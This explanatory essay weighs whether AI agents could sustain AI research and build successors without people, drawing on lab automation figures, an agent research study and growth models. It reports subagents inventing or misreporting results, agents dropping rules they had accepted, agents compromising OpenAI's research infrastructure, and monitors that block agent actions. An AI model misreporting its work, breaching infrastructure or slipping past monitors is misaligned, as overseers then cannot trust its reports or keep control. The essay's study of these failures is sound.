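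Long training can also leave a network less able to learn new things. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, and it may be why resetting part of the network helped the small agents that Cook and colleagues trained. Starting again from random weights avoids the problem but means training a successor.

### What a successor needs

The simplest way to make a successor would be to repeat the old training recipe on newer data. An AI population that had kept the training software might manage this with little research. It would need more research if the new chips could not run the old software, or if AI models had generated so much of the new data that the old recipe no longer worked.

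OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes what improving a model involves. Researchers design a change, write tests to judge it, and build the software to try it at scale. They watch for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, then add the changes that worked to the main training run. A failure at any step can delay the rest.

AI systems can already do part of the work of preparing data. Yang and colleagues describe Craw4LLM, a program that estimates how useful web pages will be for training and visits the most promising ones first. It achieved over 95% of the performance of an ideal selection while visiting only 21% of the pages. Without people, better selection could make the archive more useful but could not add new material to it.

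Experiments need a great deal of hardware. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024. Almost all the rest went to experiments. At that ratio, a population that could train a successor in one month would first need the same machines for nine months of experiments to work out how. During that time the machines would be wearing out, and the population would also need them for its other work.

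A person or an AI system must also decide which experiments are worth running and whether the new model is better than the old one. Much of the dispute about automated research is about this kind of judgement.

### If every researcher stopped work

Ajeya Cotra's test for AI research is whether agents could keep it going if people stopped. In her post on Planned Obsolescence, she expected them to get stuck within weeks, but acknowledged that tens of thousands of agents might produce huge piles of bad code and still advance the field a little over years. She thought adequacy in AI research, the point at which machines alone can make some progress, was very close and might already have been reached.

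She also pointed out that nobody would easily notice when it did. A company has no reason to hand its research over to agents that can barely do it, so the test would not normally happen. Her guess is therefore based on what agents do while people can still help them.

An AI population without people could accept much slower progress than a company could, because it would have no competitors, but hardware failures would limit how long it could take. If only 39% of the processors still worked after ten years, as in the earlier calculation, a team of agents that needed 20 years to produce a useful successor might not have enough machines left to train it.

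### What the laboratories report

In September 2026, Anthropic published its own measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The scale comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or AL4, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

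None of the measured work had reached AL5, where the system would on its own find a problem, decide what to do about it, test a solution and put it into use. The 26% is therefore not the share of work that would continue without people. If a supervisor spends ten minutes correcting the direction of a week's work, the AI still does most of the task, but the work might have been useless without her.

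OpenAI reported in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. By mid-August, its research organisation was running agents for the equivalent of 3.1 working days for every day of human work. But in the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and OpenAI says people still set its priorities and judge which results to pursue.

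The number of tasks that succeeded without intervention is also an uncertain guide to adequacy. Some interventions may have been essential, while others may only have saved time for an agent that would eventually have recovered on its own. The published figures do not separate the two.

Both companies measured themselves, using records that outsiders cannot easily check. In February, for example, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, automating research. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do research in key fields.

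Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that standard tests may not reflect how much real work AI has taken over. They propose tracking other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital.

Speeding up part of the work tends to reveal another part that is still slow. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, people's review of that code became the main constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Amdahl's law describes this. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by:

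overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

If AI did 90% of the work instantly, the job would be ten times faster, because people would still need as long as before to do the remaining 10%. Without people to do that part, the job would never be finished. Machines that could do only 19 out of 20 industrial tasks would eventually have to stop for the same reason.

### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested how agents handle a whole research project. They asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers for each paper's main research question, gave each question to an agent, and had the researchers grade the result as they would a conference submission. Because the papers were not yet public, the agent could not have found the answers online or learned them in training.

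One question was how to describe and control the personalities that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a certain kind of model starts receiving data unlike the data it was trained to handle. An AI population could use such a detector too, because its sensors and surroundings would keep changing.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 for up to six days. It had $3,000 to spend on the model and separate credits for experiments, and it could create subagents. People fixed a software fault, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but gave no advice about the research.

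The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed earlier work, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environments. One debugged four rented machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. In a survey Kirgis and colleagues ran beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

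The papers were poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, one author gave a 2 and the other a 1, and both would have rejected them. Both authors found the agents' starting ideas reasonable and similar to their own, so the agents had understood the questions. They went wrong in the research that followed. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches in the first 14 hours, rejected them all on weak evidence, and spent the remaining days arguing that the detector could not exist.

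An AI reviewer that saw only the finished draft did not recommend acceptance in any of the 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats or claiming less. Neither started again, although they had spent less than half of their model budget.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent spent its $3,000, mostly on trying out ideas, in a little over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It found a set of real data that had changed over time, an improvement on the mostly artificial changes used before, but again made no new contribution.

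The study covers only two questions. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, but the team published the reviews so that others could check them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which Kirgis and colleagues had not tested.

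The study is also an imperfect substitute for Cotra's test. Conferences select for new and interesting results, while an AI population might need only a model that worked a little better. Agents have done well at such tasks, where a program can score each attempt. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human baselines at making a small language model train faster. A population could make progress for some time by improving such scores, but it would have to find a new approach once the scores stopped rising or stopped reflecting what it needed.

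### Whether better AI makes research fast enough

An AI system that improves the next one may also speed up the research on the one after that. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would be strong enough to make progress keep accelerating without more people or computers. In their model, three numbers decide the answer:

r × e × c > 1

Here r is how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort. It is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. c is the number of points, about 6.5, that a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. e is how much research effort rises with each extra point, and it would have to be at least 15%.

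Cunningham and colleagues estimated e from a claim by Anthropic's staff that Claude had made them four times as productive. They consider this an overestimate. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, so even a fourfold increase implies a productivity gain of only about 9% per point. The product is then about 0.6.

As a rough illustration, a 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms would increase research effort enough to produce a further improvement of about 1.8-fold. That would lead to another of about 1.4-fold, then 1.2-fold, with each gain smaller than the last. Cunningham and colleagues add that e has probably been rising and may pass the threshold soon, though their inputs are very uncertain.

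A product below 1 doesn't mean that progress would stop. It means that progress would slow down unless people kept adding researchers and computers, and an AI population might be content with slow progress. To find out whether it would get even that, one has to look at what happens when the human researchers are gone. In a simple form of the model on which Cunningham and colleagues build, the rate of improvement is:

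new improvements = L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of human researchers, A is how efficient algorithms already are, and λ and β are positive constants. If L is zero, algorithms stop improving, however efficient they already are. The fuller model adds AI's own contribution to research. In that model, progress continues without people only if AI can replace every kind of human work that research requires, which is the same question Cotra raises.

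Computing power could become the next limit. Much past progress in algorithms has helped large models more than small ones, so it may have depended on the growing supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with this formula, where T is the computing power used for training:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If T stays at 100, raising A from 20 to 100 increases capability from 2,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. An AI population that could not make more chips might therefore run out of improvements even if its agents were excellent researchers. The limit may be less severe in practice, because people may have found algorithms that suit large models only because they were building large models. Agents with a fixed supply of chips would have more reason to look for methods that work well with the chips they have.

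### When small errors build up

Even a population that needed no new ideas would have to operate for years without leaving a serious mistake uncorrected. Suppose the agents have a 0.1% chance each day of making an error that could ruin their work. The table shows the chance that no such error gets past the checks, assuming errors on different days are independent.

| Share of errors that checks catch | No missed error in one year | No missed error in ten years |
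|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 3% |
| 90% | 96% | 69% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 96% |

Without checks, a system that runs without failing on 999 days out of 1,000 would almost certainly fail within ten years. If one checker catches 90% of errors, adding a second that also catches 90% would raise the share caught to 99%, but only if the two don't tend to miss the same errors, as copies of the same model would.

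Most errors are less serious but can accumulate. If agents add 100 faults a year to their software and never remove any, there will be 1,000 after ten years. If a yearly inspection removes half of all the faults present, the number left after each inspection will approach 100. If it removes only a tenth, the number will approach 900. The population can tolerate some faults, but its inspections have to find old ones as well as new ones.

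In the six-day projects, agents caught several errors in how their plans were carried out. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the lead agent, which had been told to check their work, found the problem every time. Another time, an agent noticed a statistical mistake that had seemed to reverse its main finding. When the plan itself was wrong, the reviewers noticed, but the agents kept it and based every later experiment on it.

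The agents also lost track of rules about exploration, reviews and page limits, which they acknowledged early on and later ignored. Both papers were too long to submit. Kirgis and colleagues think this happened partly because the software shortened the agents' working memory as it filled up. In a population of agents that ran for decades, the software would do this thousands of times and could drop a safety rule each time.

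Agents may also stop working early. On PostTrainBench, a test in which agents improve small language models, people had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time ran out. A program can restart an idle agent, as Kirgis and colleagues' software did in the GPT-5.6 run, but deciding whether the work is worth continuing is harder to automate.

Larger operations still rely on people for unusual cases. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. According to Mint, an automatic monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. That is more than 20,000 blocked actions, though not all of them would have done harm. A separate system flagged about 100,000 records a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of the most important cases went to people.

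Fifty cases a week are not much work, but they are the ones the company wants a human to decide. OpenAI also had to intervene in July 2026, when it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. A population of AI agents without people would need some part that could shut down the rest and that the other agents could not alter.

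In research, too, a fixed rule could force an agent to start again after, say, five rejections, whatever it thought of its progress. Kirgis and colleagues tried a rule of this kind, which barred the agents from writing their papers during the first 48 hours. But they let a subagent waive it if the exploration seemed sufficient, and both agents still committed themselves too early.
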